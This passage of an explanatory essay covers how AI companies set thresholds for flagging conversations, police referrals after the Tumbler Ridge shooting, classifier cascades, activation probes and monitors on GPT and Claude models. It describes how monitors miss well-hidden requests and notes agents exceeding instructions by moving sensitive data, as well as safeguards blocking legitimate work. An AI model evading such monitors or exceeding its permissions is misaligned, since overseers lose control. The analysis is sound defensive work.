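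Such a disagreement can matter more when the threshold is low. Changing the ratio from 9:1 to 4:1 lowers the threshold from 90% to 80%, which probably adds few reports. Changing it from 1:9 to 1:99 lowers the threshold from 10% to 1%, which could multiply the number of reports because weak signals are far more common than strong ones.

Companies usually write their referral rules in words rather than as probabilities. In 2025, OpenAI's bar for telling the police was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". One reviewer might call a 10% risk credible and another might want 60%, without either noticing that they weigh wrongful referrals against missed attacks differently. The word "imminent" adds a separate condition. If an attack is months away, a company can often wait for better evidence before taking a step that would badly hurt an innocent person. But waiting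 only helps if the company can still see what the user does, which it can't after banning them.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, a user in British Columbia described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account for human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. About a dozen employees discussed the case, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting. Some saw warning signs of real violence and urged senior managers to contact Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, because management decided that the case did not meet the bar.

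The user then opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for recognizing returning offenders failed to detect. On February 10, 2026, the user, by then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, and then an educational assistant and five students aged 12 and 13 at her former school in Tumbler Ridge. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) gives the police account. At least 25 other people were wounded, and she killed herself. OpenAI contacted the police after it learned of the attack, and found the second account only after her name became public.

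On February 26, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" in June 2025 (O'Leary, 2026). She said OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be about to commit violence without discussing the target, means and timing with ChatGPT, and that it would have referred the account under the new criteria. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reassessment of the thresholds that OpenAI's automated systems use to detect possible violence.

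That last promise addresses a part of the pipeline that had worked for the first account. The automated threshold was low enough to catch it, people read the conversations, and some of them recognized the danger. The outcome depended on the referral threshold, so a lower automated threshold would have given reviewers more conversations to read without changing what management did about that account. The system did fail to detect the second account, but under the old criteria, detecting it might only have led to another ban.

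O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had brought in experts to refine the criteria "several months ago", so the work probably began before the attack. She did not mention rechecking accounts that the company had banned under the older, stricter rules. A company that lowers a referral threshold should review the serious cases it has already closed, since some may now meet the new one.

### What hindsight leaves out

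OpenAI applied the same threshold to this user and to everyone else who wrote similar things, and it has not published how many such accounts it flagged. The fact that this user went on to kill is therefore not enough to show that the threshold was too high.

Suppose there were 1,000 such accounts in a year, and one of their owners committed an attack. Without further evidence, the chance for each account was 0.1%, and reporting all of them would make sense only if missing an attack were at least 999 times as bad as a wrongful report. Many people would accept that ratio for the deaths of eight people. If there were 50,000 such accounts, the police would receive about 137 reports a day, and a missed attack would have to be at least 49,999 times as bad as a wrongful report. The police also can't prevent every attack they hear about. If they would stop one in four, a missed attack would have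 to be about 4,000 times as bad as a wrongful report with 1,000 accounts, and about 200,000 times as bad with 50,000.

This calculation treats all the accounts as equally suspicious, but OpenAI's staff had read the conversations. Their concern may have meant that this user was far more dangerous than the average one they flagged. How much more depends on how often they urged managers to call the police, which isn't public either. If they did so five times a year, ignoring them is hard to defend, but if they did so every day, management had more reason to apply a stricter test.

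It is also unclear what management disagreed with. The Next Web (2026) reports that some employees saw "an imminent risk of serious harm to others", while leadership applied what a spokesperson later called a "higher threshold". Managers may have considered an attack less likely than their staff did, or they may have agreed about the risk and given more weight to the harm of a wrongful report. More training for reviewers might help resolve a disagreement about the risk, but not one about how much weight to give that harm.

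OpenAI has since pointed out in court that ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). These figures support OpenAI's claim that the model often responded safely. They also support counting refusals, because one refusal is a weak sign of danger but hundreds to the same person are worth a reviewer's time. OpenAI's plan to pause accounts after several ended chats applies the same principle.

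### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI published its looser criteria in April 2026. On October 30, it said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September and that they were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that little can be learned from the number. OpenAI did not say how many users or conversations the referrals came from, which countries they went to, how many led to arrests or charges, or how many it had made in earlier quarters.

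If ChatGPT still had at least the 800 million or so weekly users it had in October 2025, OpenAI referred at most about one user in four million during the quarter, or about two people a day worldwide. Anthropic, by contrast, banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, almost eight times as many as in the previous six months. Those bans cover every kind of violation, including use from countries Anthropic doesn't serve, but they suggest that companies close accounts much more readily than they call the police.

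Reports of child abuse material are far more common than police referrals for violence. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the American clearinghouse for January to June 2026, or about 700 a day. American law requires companies to report such material when they find it, but largely leaves referrals for planned violence to their judgment. The same page lists only 28 emergency requests from governments for user data in those six months. So when a conversation with ChatGPT suggests an emergency, it is usually OpenAI that contacts the authorities rather than the other way round.

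None of these comparisons shows whether 200 referrals is too many or too few. To judge that, an outsider would need to know how many of the people OpenAI reported were dangerous, and how many dangerous people it considered reporting but didn't. OpenAI reported about 20 harmless people to the police in three months if 90% of its referrals were right, and about 160 if only 20% were.

OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. The report will contain anonymized examples, policy changes and supporting data. Rijo notes that the company hasn't committed to publishing referral counts by country or the number of accounts it bans, and that OpenAI itself will decide which findings are meaningful. The most useful addition would be the outcomes of past referrals, including those in which the police found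 nothing. OpenAI could report these only if police forces shared them, and banks have found that such feedback is rare.

### Referrals that led to arrests

The referral with the clearest outcome involves a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida. After his girlfriend left him in March 2026, he told ChatGPT that he would kill her by the end of the month. He described a plan to wait outside her gym with flowers, and to shoot her and then himself if she refused to take him back. According to the 虎嗅网 article *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026, roughly "The first person arrested after an AI called the police"), an automated check flagged the conversations, reviewers read them, and OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which passed the records to the local sheriff about six days before his arrest.

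The detectives compared the conversations with text messages he had sent the woman, who described him as erratic, jealous and controlling. He pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years of probation, the first two with an ankle monitor. The case is not evidence that he would have killed her. He told ChatGPT he had bought several guns, but his lawyer said he owned none, according to 박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*. Still, he was harassing her, she had good reason to be afraid, and the referral gave the police a way to protect her.

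Police in Brazil arrested a 36-year-old farmer, accusing him of using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had informed the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. He spent 54 days in custody and was released on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI cited a news report on this case to support its claim that referrals disrupt plots. But an arrest 54 days before August 13 would have been in June, so this referral can't be one of the 200 from the third quarter.

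Anthropic also refers users to the police. On September 26, a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day she wrote that she had a new gun. Monitoring software flagged the messages, and Anthropic's reviewers reported them to the police. Deputies arrested her at home, and she now faces a felony charge of making a written threat of a mass shooting or terrorism (Constantin, *‘You are never truly anonymous’*, 2026). According to the sheriff, she later said she uses AI like a "diary". Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to share data with the police when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm. Downing counts this as at least the third such conversation to reach the police since August (*Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*, 2026).

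The reviewers' decision is easy to understand, since the messages named a target and mentioned a weapon. But if she is telling the truth about the diary, people saw the threat only because Anthropic passed it on. A check by the police might have been justified even if a felony charge was not.

### Privacy and false accusations

Critics of referrals argue that people will stop confiding in chatbots once they know a conversation may reach the police. 虎嗅网 warns that users may censor themselves, and that those who most need help may hide that need. Therapists face a similar problem. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court ruled that a therapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person, even though this breaks confidentiality.

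OpenAI reduces this problem by directing people who may hurt themselves to support and not reporting them to the police, so most people in crisis should have little to fear from a referral. This policy is harder to apply to someone like the Florida analyst, who talked about killing both his former girlfriend and himself. It also can reassure only users who know about it.

Referrals also become less effective if dangerous users start hiding their plans. OpenAI told the court that the Tumbler Ridge shooter disliked ChatGPT's safer answers after updates in late 2025, that she said she would use another AI model, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. Her complaint was about the answers, not the police, but it shows how easily a user can leave. A threshold that looks sensible for one company may prevent less harm than expected if its competitors monitor less.

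The second objection is that companies will report innocent people. Companies reply that trained staff read a conversation before anyone calls the police, and that the police investigate before they arrest. This is a good defense when investigators have other evidence, as they did with the analyst's text messages, but a weaker one when the conversation is the only evidence. A company can help by sending the model's replies as well as the user's messages, because the replies may show that the user and the model were writing fiction or that the model steered the conversation. But this gives the police more private material about someone who may have done nothing wrong.

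The harm from a wrongful report also depends on what the police do with it. One force may send an officer for a short conversation, while another may keep a suspect in jail for weeks. If the Brazilian farmer is innocent, OpenAI's false alarm deprived him of 54 days of freedom. A company that operates in 100 countries should probably require stronger evidence where the police are likely to lock people up before checking, although saying so openly would be awkward. The direct contacts that OpenAI promised Canada could help, since an agreed procedure makes the consequences of a referral more predictable.

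虎嗅网 also criticizes the lack of outside oversight. American law allows a platform to volunteer user data in an emergency, but companies largely decide what counts as one, and users have no say. Unlike an account ban, an arrest can't be undone by an appeal.

### Courts and legislation

Victims' families began suing OpenAI in California in April 2026, alleging that the company overruled its own safety team. British Columbia joined them on September 21. The province wants damages and a court order that would change how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. Sharma (2026) stresses in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that the claims are untested and that no court has applied a duty to warn to an AI company.

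On December 7, OpenAI asked the courts to dismiss the lawsuits. It argued that it does not have the duty a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens a "readily identifiable person". That standard would cover the Florida analyst, who talked about one particular woman. It may not cover someone who describes shootings without naming a victim, which is the kind of case OpenAI's looser criteria were written for. So OpenAI now says it would report users it believes the law does not require it to report. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has publicly apologized for not alerting the police.

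The evidence needed to judge the decision of June 2025 may soon become public. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general said in September that OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history with the province. On December 3, a federal judge refused to keep the conversations entirely sealed and allowed only narrow redactions, such as removing instructions for making weapons. She directed the plaintiffs to file their amended complaints publicly on December 8, but postponed a decision on the complete logs. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, the American law on when platforms may disclose users' messages, applies to ChatGPT.

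Canada's Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, would require chatbot companies to act responsibly and to have crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026). The head of a Canadian AI safety group called the bill an important first step whose effect will depend on the details. British Columbia welcomed it but said it fell short of what the province wanted. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on how the bill affects constitutional rights, lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable searches among the rights at stake. A crisis protocol would still need a threshold for each step, and someone would have to decide whether the government or the company sets those thresholds.

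If the plaintiffs win, AI companies could have the same incentive to over-report that banks have. Child-safety tip lines already struggle with the number of reports they receive. A legislator who wants companies to warn the police could limit over-reporting by also requiring companies to publish how many of their referrals turned out to be wrong.

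## Arranging cheap and expensive checks in stages

The mildest response to an alert is to run a second, better check on the conversation. The user notices at most a short delay, so a false alarm does little harm beyond the expense of running the second check. The first check can therefore be very sensitive. The last one has to be much stricter, because its alerts take up reviewers' time or block someone's work. A company that arranges its checks in stages, which engineers call a cascade, can aim for high recall at the start and high precision at the end.

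### Two thresholds for the invented service

At the lowest of its four thresholds, the invented service flags 55,660 conversations a day, 95 of them harmful. Paying people $2 to read each one costs more than it saves. Suppose an AI reviewer reads them first and passes on 95% of the harmful conversations and 1% of the harmless ones. That leaves people about 90 harmful conversations (95 × 0.95) and 556 harmless ones (55,565 × 0.01) to read.

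People then receive about 646 cases, of which 14% are real incidents. Without the AI reviewer, a threshold that sends people about the same number of cases, 660, finds only 60 incidents. The staged arrangement catches 50% more incidents for about the same amount of human work.

The table assumes that an AI review costs one cent and that catching an incident prevents $1,000 of harm. It leaves out the cost of running the classifier.

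| Arrangement | AI reviewer reads | People read | Incidents caught | Cost of reviews | Total loss per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier at step 2, then people | 0 | 660 | 60 | $1,320 | $41,320 |
| Classifier at step 3, then people | 0 | 5,660 | 85 | $11,320 | $26,320 |
| Classifier at step 4, then AI reviewer, then people | 55,660 | 646 | 90 | $1,849 | $11,849 |
| AI reviewer on everything, then people | 1,000,000 | 10,094 | 95 | $30,188 | $35,188 |

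The staged arrangement has by far the lowest loss, and its loss would still be lower than step 3's if an AI review cost 27 cents. People also read only a tenth as many harmless conversations as in step 3, which matters to users who don't want strangers reading what they write. Dropping the classifier and having the AI reviewer read everything would catch five more incidents, at a cost of about $5,700 for each additional one.

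The threshold formula gives each check its own threshold. When the classifier sends a harmless conversation to the AI reviewer, the company pays one cent for that review and has a 1% chance of paying $2 for a human one, so the expected cost is three cents. Sending a harmful conversation has a 95% chance of averting $1,000 of harm, so the expected benefit is $950. The classifier should therefore send any conversation whose chance of being harmful is above 0.03 / 950, or about 1 in 32,000, compared with the threshold of 1 in 500 for a human review.

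Lowering the classifier's threshold from step 3 to step 4 adds 50,000 conversations, of which 10, or 1 in 5,000, contain incidents. That rate is far too low to justify having people read them all, but high enough to justify using the AI reviewer. Catching each of these incidents costs $10,000 if people read every added conversation, and about $160 if the AI reviewer screens them first.

For any two checks in a row,

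recall = R₁ × R₂

false-positive rate = F₁ × F₂

where R₂ and F₂ are the second check's rates on conversations that the first one has flagged. In the example, recall is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, and the false-positive rate is 5.6% × 1%, or 0.056%. The AI reviewer costs the pipeline a twentieth of its recall and removes 99% of its false alarms.

The average computing cost per conversation is

cost = c₁ + e × c₂

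where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two checks and e is the share of traffic that the first passes to the second.

### When both checks make the same mistakes

The AI reviewer's 1% error rate is the assumption most likely to be wrong, because the reviewer may make the same mistakes as the classifier. Suppose it wrongly forwards 10% of the classifier's false alarms to people. They then get 5,647 cases, 90 of them real. Without the AI reviewer, as in step 3, they read 5,660 cases, 85 of them real, so adding the reviewer would catch only five more incidents a day. A company should therefore test its AI reviewer on a sample of the classifier's alerts instead of on random conversations.

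Recall can suffer in the same way. The ten incidents that the classifier finds only at its lowest threshold are probably well disguised, and the AI reviewer may have trouble with them too. If the reviewer recognizes 95% of the other 85 but only half of these ten, the pipeline catches 86 incidents instead of 90.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a family of models released in July, shows how correlated such mistakes can be. OpenAI monitors conversations for dangerous help with biology and cyberattacks. The monitor checks both the user's prompt and the model's answer, so it has two chances to catch each case. The last column of the table is a calculation of what recall would be if the two checks missed cases independently.

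| | Recall on the prompt | Recall on the answer | Overall recall | Overall, if misses were unrelated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 94.9% |

If "overall" means that at least one of the two checks caught the case, the system misses about four times as many cases as it would if the checks' errors were unrelated. In cybersecurity, adding the prompt check raises recall by less than one percentage point over the answer check alone. This is plausible because when the purpose of a request is well hidden, it will often be hidden in the answer too. OpenAI built the test from difficult cases, so recall on ordinary traffic may be different.

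To make such errors less alike, OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous biology requests separately from training the classifiers.

### How Anthropic cut the cost of its classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes four systems that Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic started with a version of its previous system, which used one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. It then replaced both with an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the prompt. The exchange classifier let through less of the harmful material but cost 50% more to run.

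To compare these systems fairly, the researchers set the thresholds so that each would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT logs. This works like a false-alarm budget, except that it limits all alerts, not just false ones. WildChat was only a rough guide to Claude's traffic, where the same systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%.

The third system was a cascade whose first classifier cost about a third as much to run as its second. The researchers set the second classifier's threshold by the 0.1% rule, which limits refusals. But they set the first classifier's threshold for recall, making it low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from Anthropic's own tests. About 10% of traffic reached the second classifier.

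If running the expensive classifier on everything costs 1, the cascade costs 1/3 for the cheap classifier, which reads everything, plus 0.1 for the expensive one, or about 0.43 in total. The cheap classifier accounts for 77% of that. The complete system cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier, but a newer, more efficient version of the expensive classifier would have cut the cost threefold on its own. The two stages account for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

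The fourth system replaced the first-stage classifier with a probe, a simple classifier that reads Claude's internal activity and takes almost no compute to run. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic. By the formula, compute use falls from 0.43 to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of its previous level, which matches the reported drop from 27.8 to 3.5.

| System | Relative computing cost | Share of live queries refused | Serious failures per 1,000 test queries |
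| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The results in the last column come from people Anthropic paid to attack the systems. A serious failure is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. They found 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries to the oldest system and one in 198,000 queries to the newest.

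The newest system probably misses less, but its one serious failure is too little data to be sure. At the oldest system's failure rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 serious failures on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The evidence that the newest system costs less to run is much stronger.

### Two figures for the same classifiers

The 0.05% refusal rate of the newest system comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on December 1, 2025. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries that the system refused, including those it was right to refuse, so it is a flag rate. Anthropic describes it as the refusal rate "on harmless queries", which would make it a false-positive rate.

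When harm is rare, the flag rate is a useful upper limit on the false-positive rate, because a system can't have more false alarms than alerts. If the invented service flagged 0.05% of its conversations, it would have 500 alerts a day. If 90 of them were real, the other 410 would give a false-positive rate of 0.041%.

A flag rate can't show how well a classifier works, because it counts real and false alerts together. The rate also rises when more people attempt misuse, even if the classifier is as accurate as before.

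Anthropic's publications give two refusal rates for the previous generation of classifiers, 0.38% and 0.073%, which describe different versions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimated that its version increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. That increase is 19 conversations, and it was not statistically significant. The version that Cunningham and colleagues built for their comparison refused a total of 0.073% of live queries in its first week of use.

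The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic claims an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but measured from 0.073% the drop is only 32%. The newest system also refuses more queries than the two before it, about 39% more than the cascade without a probe. These extra refusals affect users, but they may well be worth accepting for an eightfold cut in cost.

### Activation probes

While a language model writes, each of its layers turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, called activations. The model computes these anyway, so a probe can use them with almost no extra computation. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1.

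Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much computation checks require for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. A linear probe on all of its layers takes about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word). A separate classifier with four billion parameters, which is small by current standards, takes about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

Training such a probe is harder than running it. The training labels mark whole exchanges as harmful or harmless, but the probe has to give a score after every token so that it can stop an answer midway. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same paragraph and only one turns harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% throughout the shared paragraph, even though nothing in it is harmful.

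The researchers solved this by weighting the error at each token in proportion to exp(z), where z is the probe's raw score there. Tokens with low scores then hardly count, so the probe can score the innocent paragraph correctly in both exchanges. A false alarm with a high score counts heavily, because in live use a single one would block the rest of the answer. The researchers also averaged the raw score over 16 tokens during training, which keeps one odd word from triggering an alert.

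On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe did almost as well as a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifier did, even with both set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. This is much less of a problem when the probe is only the first stage, because a biologist's question that it flags goes to the second classifier instead of being refused.

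When the probe passes an exchange on, its raw score still makes up 55% of the final score, and the second classifier's score makes up the other 45%. Combining them worked better than using either alone, while combining two ordinary classifiers gained little. This is probably because the probe's scores were less correlated with the ordinary classifier's than two ordinary classifiers' scores were with each other. The researchers chose the best weights on the same data they used for testing, which may inflate the result slightly, but equal weights did nearly as well.

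Google also uses probes, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a different rule for passing cases on. If the probe is confident that a request is harmful or harmless, its decision stands. A language model reads the case only when the probe is uncertain, because a second opinion is worth getting only if it could change the outcome.

A probe paired with Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's faster models, did better on the test data than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. If the probe costs almost nothing, Flash read only about 2% of the cases. More generally, the researchers could use a language model less than 10% of the time and still miss less harm than when it read everything. Probes have trouble with very long inputs, so the researchers designed a new kind, MultiMax, which was more accurate on such inputs than existing probes. Google has since put probes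 into production to guard against the use of Gemini for cyberattacks.

Google's rule uses less computing because obvious cases of harm also skip the language model. Anthropic's rule seems safer where an alert leads directly to a block, because the probe's score alone can't block an answer. When a harm is very rare, most alerts may be false even at high probe scores.

### OpenAI's topic filter

The first stage of a cascade can also look for something easier to detect than harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a monitor in which a fast classifier decides only whether a conversation is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, compares the content with OpenAI's categories of biological threats and decides whether the user may see it. A malicious user can hide their intent by claiming to be developing a vaccine, but they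 probably can't hide the topic as easily while getting detailed help with a virus.

The topic classifier had a recall of 96.0% and a precision of 73.7%. The reasoning model had a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7% on a deliberately difficult test, which included borderline cases and attacks that an earlier version had missed. OpenAI says it optimized for high recall and accepted that the system would sometimes block safe uses.

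Multiplying the two recall figures gives 80%, but the system may catch a larger or smaller share of dangerous conversations than that. The 96.0% was measured on all conversations about biology, and dangerous ones may be easier or harder to recognize as biology than homework is. The later figure of 94.8% for GPT-5.6 avoids this problem because OpenAI measured the system from end to end. The higher figure doesn't show that the monitor improved, since the test cases were different, and OpenAI considers the newer reasoning monitor about as good as the one for GPT-5.5.

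The drawback of a topic filter is that it passes on more conversations when the topic is more common, however few are dangerous. If 2% of the invented service's conversations were about biology, a filter with OpenAI's recall and precision would pass on about 26,000 a day. Reasoning about that many would take a lot of computing. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total computing in some launches, even though small, fast classifiers with high recall selected what the reasoning model read in areas such as biology and self-harm.

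Anthropic's figure of roughly 1% is much lower, but it covers only one family of weapons risks and doesn't include a reasoning model. OpenAI's extra computing also lets it change a rule without training a new classifier, because its reasoning model reads the written policy each time. The company often launches with strict policies and a lot of computing, then adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks.

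The more expensive check isn't always more accurate. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on the public versions of its reasoning classifier says that a traditional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform them. In a hard internal test, OpenAI's internal reasoning classifier judged 52.2% of items correctly under several policies at once, and the larger public version 46.3%. On ToxicChat, a public set of user queries to a chatbot, the smaller public version scored slightly higher than the larger one. Before paying for a second stage, a company should check that it recognizes the harm in question better than the first stage does.

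### Pauses and blocks in newer models

With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read activations in the two larger models of the family. If the classifiers detect signs of a harmful answer, the system pauses the output while a separate check decides whether it is harmful. If it is harmless, the output resumes. A false alarm only makes the user wait briefly, so the classifiers' threshold can be low.

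The final decision to block still affects people doing legitimate work. OpenAI says the cybersecurity safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of these models, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. It acknowledges that they can inconvenience harmless users, who can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

An outside test suggests lower recall than OpenAI's 94.8%. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and answered 99% of safe ones, while the best models refuse over 90% of the high-risk prompts. The two results don't necessarily conflict. SecureBio, which works on preventing biological threats, wrote its own prompts and decided for itself which ones a model should refuse. Its test also covered the model's own refusals, not only the monitor. SecureBio noted too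 that some of the answers it counted as failures were riskier than others.

SecureBio repeated the test on OpenAI's next large model, Astra, which was released in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra refused 82.9% of the prompts that SecureBio wanted refused and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, recall was about 17 percentage points higher, but the false-positive rate rose from 1% to 4.7%.

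Suppose a service receives 100,000 biology questions, 100 of them dangerous. Moving from GPT-5.6 Sol's rates to Astra's would stop about 17 more dangerous requests and refuse about 3,700 more harmless ones, or roughly 220 harmless requests refused for each additional dangerous one stopped. Many people would accept that if the danger is a biological weapon, but it would not be worth it to prevent minor mistakes in a school laboratory.

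Astra also has a monitor for misbehavior by the model itself, based on the one OpenAI uses internally. It reads the model's reasoning and actions for signs that an agent is exceeding its instructions, for example by moving sensitive data without permission. OpenAI runs it on all external use of Astra with tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". The monitor runs while the agent works, so the agent doesn't have to wait for approval, but it may do harm before the monitor steps in.

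When the monitor finds a potentially serious problem, it can pause or end the task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the additional checks may interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work that doesn't seem related to cybersecurity. A long task, like a user with many harmless conversations, gives the monitor many chances to raise a false alarm. If each step of a harmless 500-step task independently had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the task would have a 39% chance of at least one.

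The harm a false alarm does also depends on how the customer uses Astra. In ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, users may be able to review what the agent did and let it continue. If the monitor stops a task running through the programming interface that other companies build on, the task can't resume, so a false alarm can waste hours of work. The monitor should arguably need stronger evidence before it ends a task there.

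## Staffing the review queue

After the automatic checks, people decide the alerts that remain, and each person can decide only so many a day. If a reviewer at the invented service gets through 100, or one about every five minutes, the four thresholds in the cost table need very different teams:

| Step | Alerts per day | Reviewers on duty | Real incidents per reviewer per day | Increase in alerts the team can absorb |
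| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60 | 1 | 30 | 67% |
| 2 | 660 | 7 | 8.6 | 6% |
| 3 | 5,660 | 57 | 1.5 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 55,660 | 557 | 0.17 | 0.07% |

If alerts arrive seven days a week and each reviewer works five, keeping 57 reviewers on duty requires employing 80, before allowing for holidays and sick leave. Staged checks shrink the team needed far more than they lower the number of incidents caught. When an AI reviewer screens the alerts from step 4, 646 a day reach people. Seven reviewers can handle that many, and they catch more incidents than the 57 at step 3.

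### Delays near full capacity

Every team in the table can do 40 more reviews a day than it needs on average. How long an alert waits depends on this spare capacity. For a single reviewer, if alerts arrive at random and some take much longer than others, the standard formula is

average time from alert to decision = 1 / (reviews possible per day − alerts per day)

measured in working days. With 60 alerts a day, the answer is 1/40 of a day, or 12 minutes. With 90 alerts it is 48 minutes, with 95 it is 96 minutes, and with 99 it is a full working day. The reviewer works at the same speed throughout. But a reviewer who has nothing to do in a quiet hour can't save that time for later, when five alerts arrive at once.

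In a large team, random ups and downs in workload mostly cancel out. The 57 reviewers at step 3, working in shifts around the clock, could be busy 99% of the time and still start on an alert within 36 minutes on average. But they would have almost no spare capacity for a lasting increase. If a new trick for getting around the model's safeguards became popular and raised the number of alerts by 10% for a week, the backlog would grow by 526 a day and reach 3,682. Once alerts returned to normal, the team could reduce it by only 40 a day and would need 92 days to catch up. With three more reviewers, the backlog would peak at 1,582 and clear within five days of alerts returning to normal.

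A late review prevents less harm. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) models this for social media, where a harmful post does damage for as long as people keep viewing it. Suppose an average incident at the invented service does $500 of harm a day for two days unless someone stops it. At the peak of the backlog, an alert waits about 0.65 days, which adds $323 of harm per incident, or about $27,000 a day at 85 incidents a day. By the time the team has caught up, the delay has caused more than $1 million of harm, while the three extra reviewers would have cost $600 a day.

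The right size of the reserve depends on how soon the harm would happen. A day's delay matters little if a user is planning something months away. If the harm is done as soon as the model answers, human review comes too late to prevent it, however short the queue is, and can only stop the user from doing it again.

### Rare incidents and attention

The cost table assumes that reviewers recognize every real incident they read. Research on visual search suggests that they will miss some, and that they will miss a larger share when real incidents are rare.

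Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In an artificial baggage-screening task, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) recounts. Later experiments found the same effect with mammograms, skin lesions and driving hazards. But *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (2013) found no such effect for lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

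Researchers have several explanations for why people miss rare targets. People who rarely find anything may stop looking sooner, or want stronger evidence before they report a target. In some experiments, they get into the habit of pressing the "nothing here" button too quickly. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention, in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

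Experts at work are affected too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough to keep cancer at about 1% of cases. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Nine months later, six of them read the same 100 cases in one session, so that half the cases showed cancer, and they missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in the clinic.

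The two settings differed in the frequency of cancer, but everyone in the later session also knew it was an experiment. Evans and colleagues point out that people should, if anything, try harder when they believe a real patient's health is at stake. The rarity of cancer therefore seems the more likely explanation.

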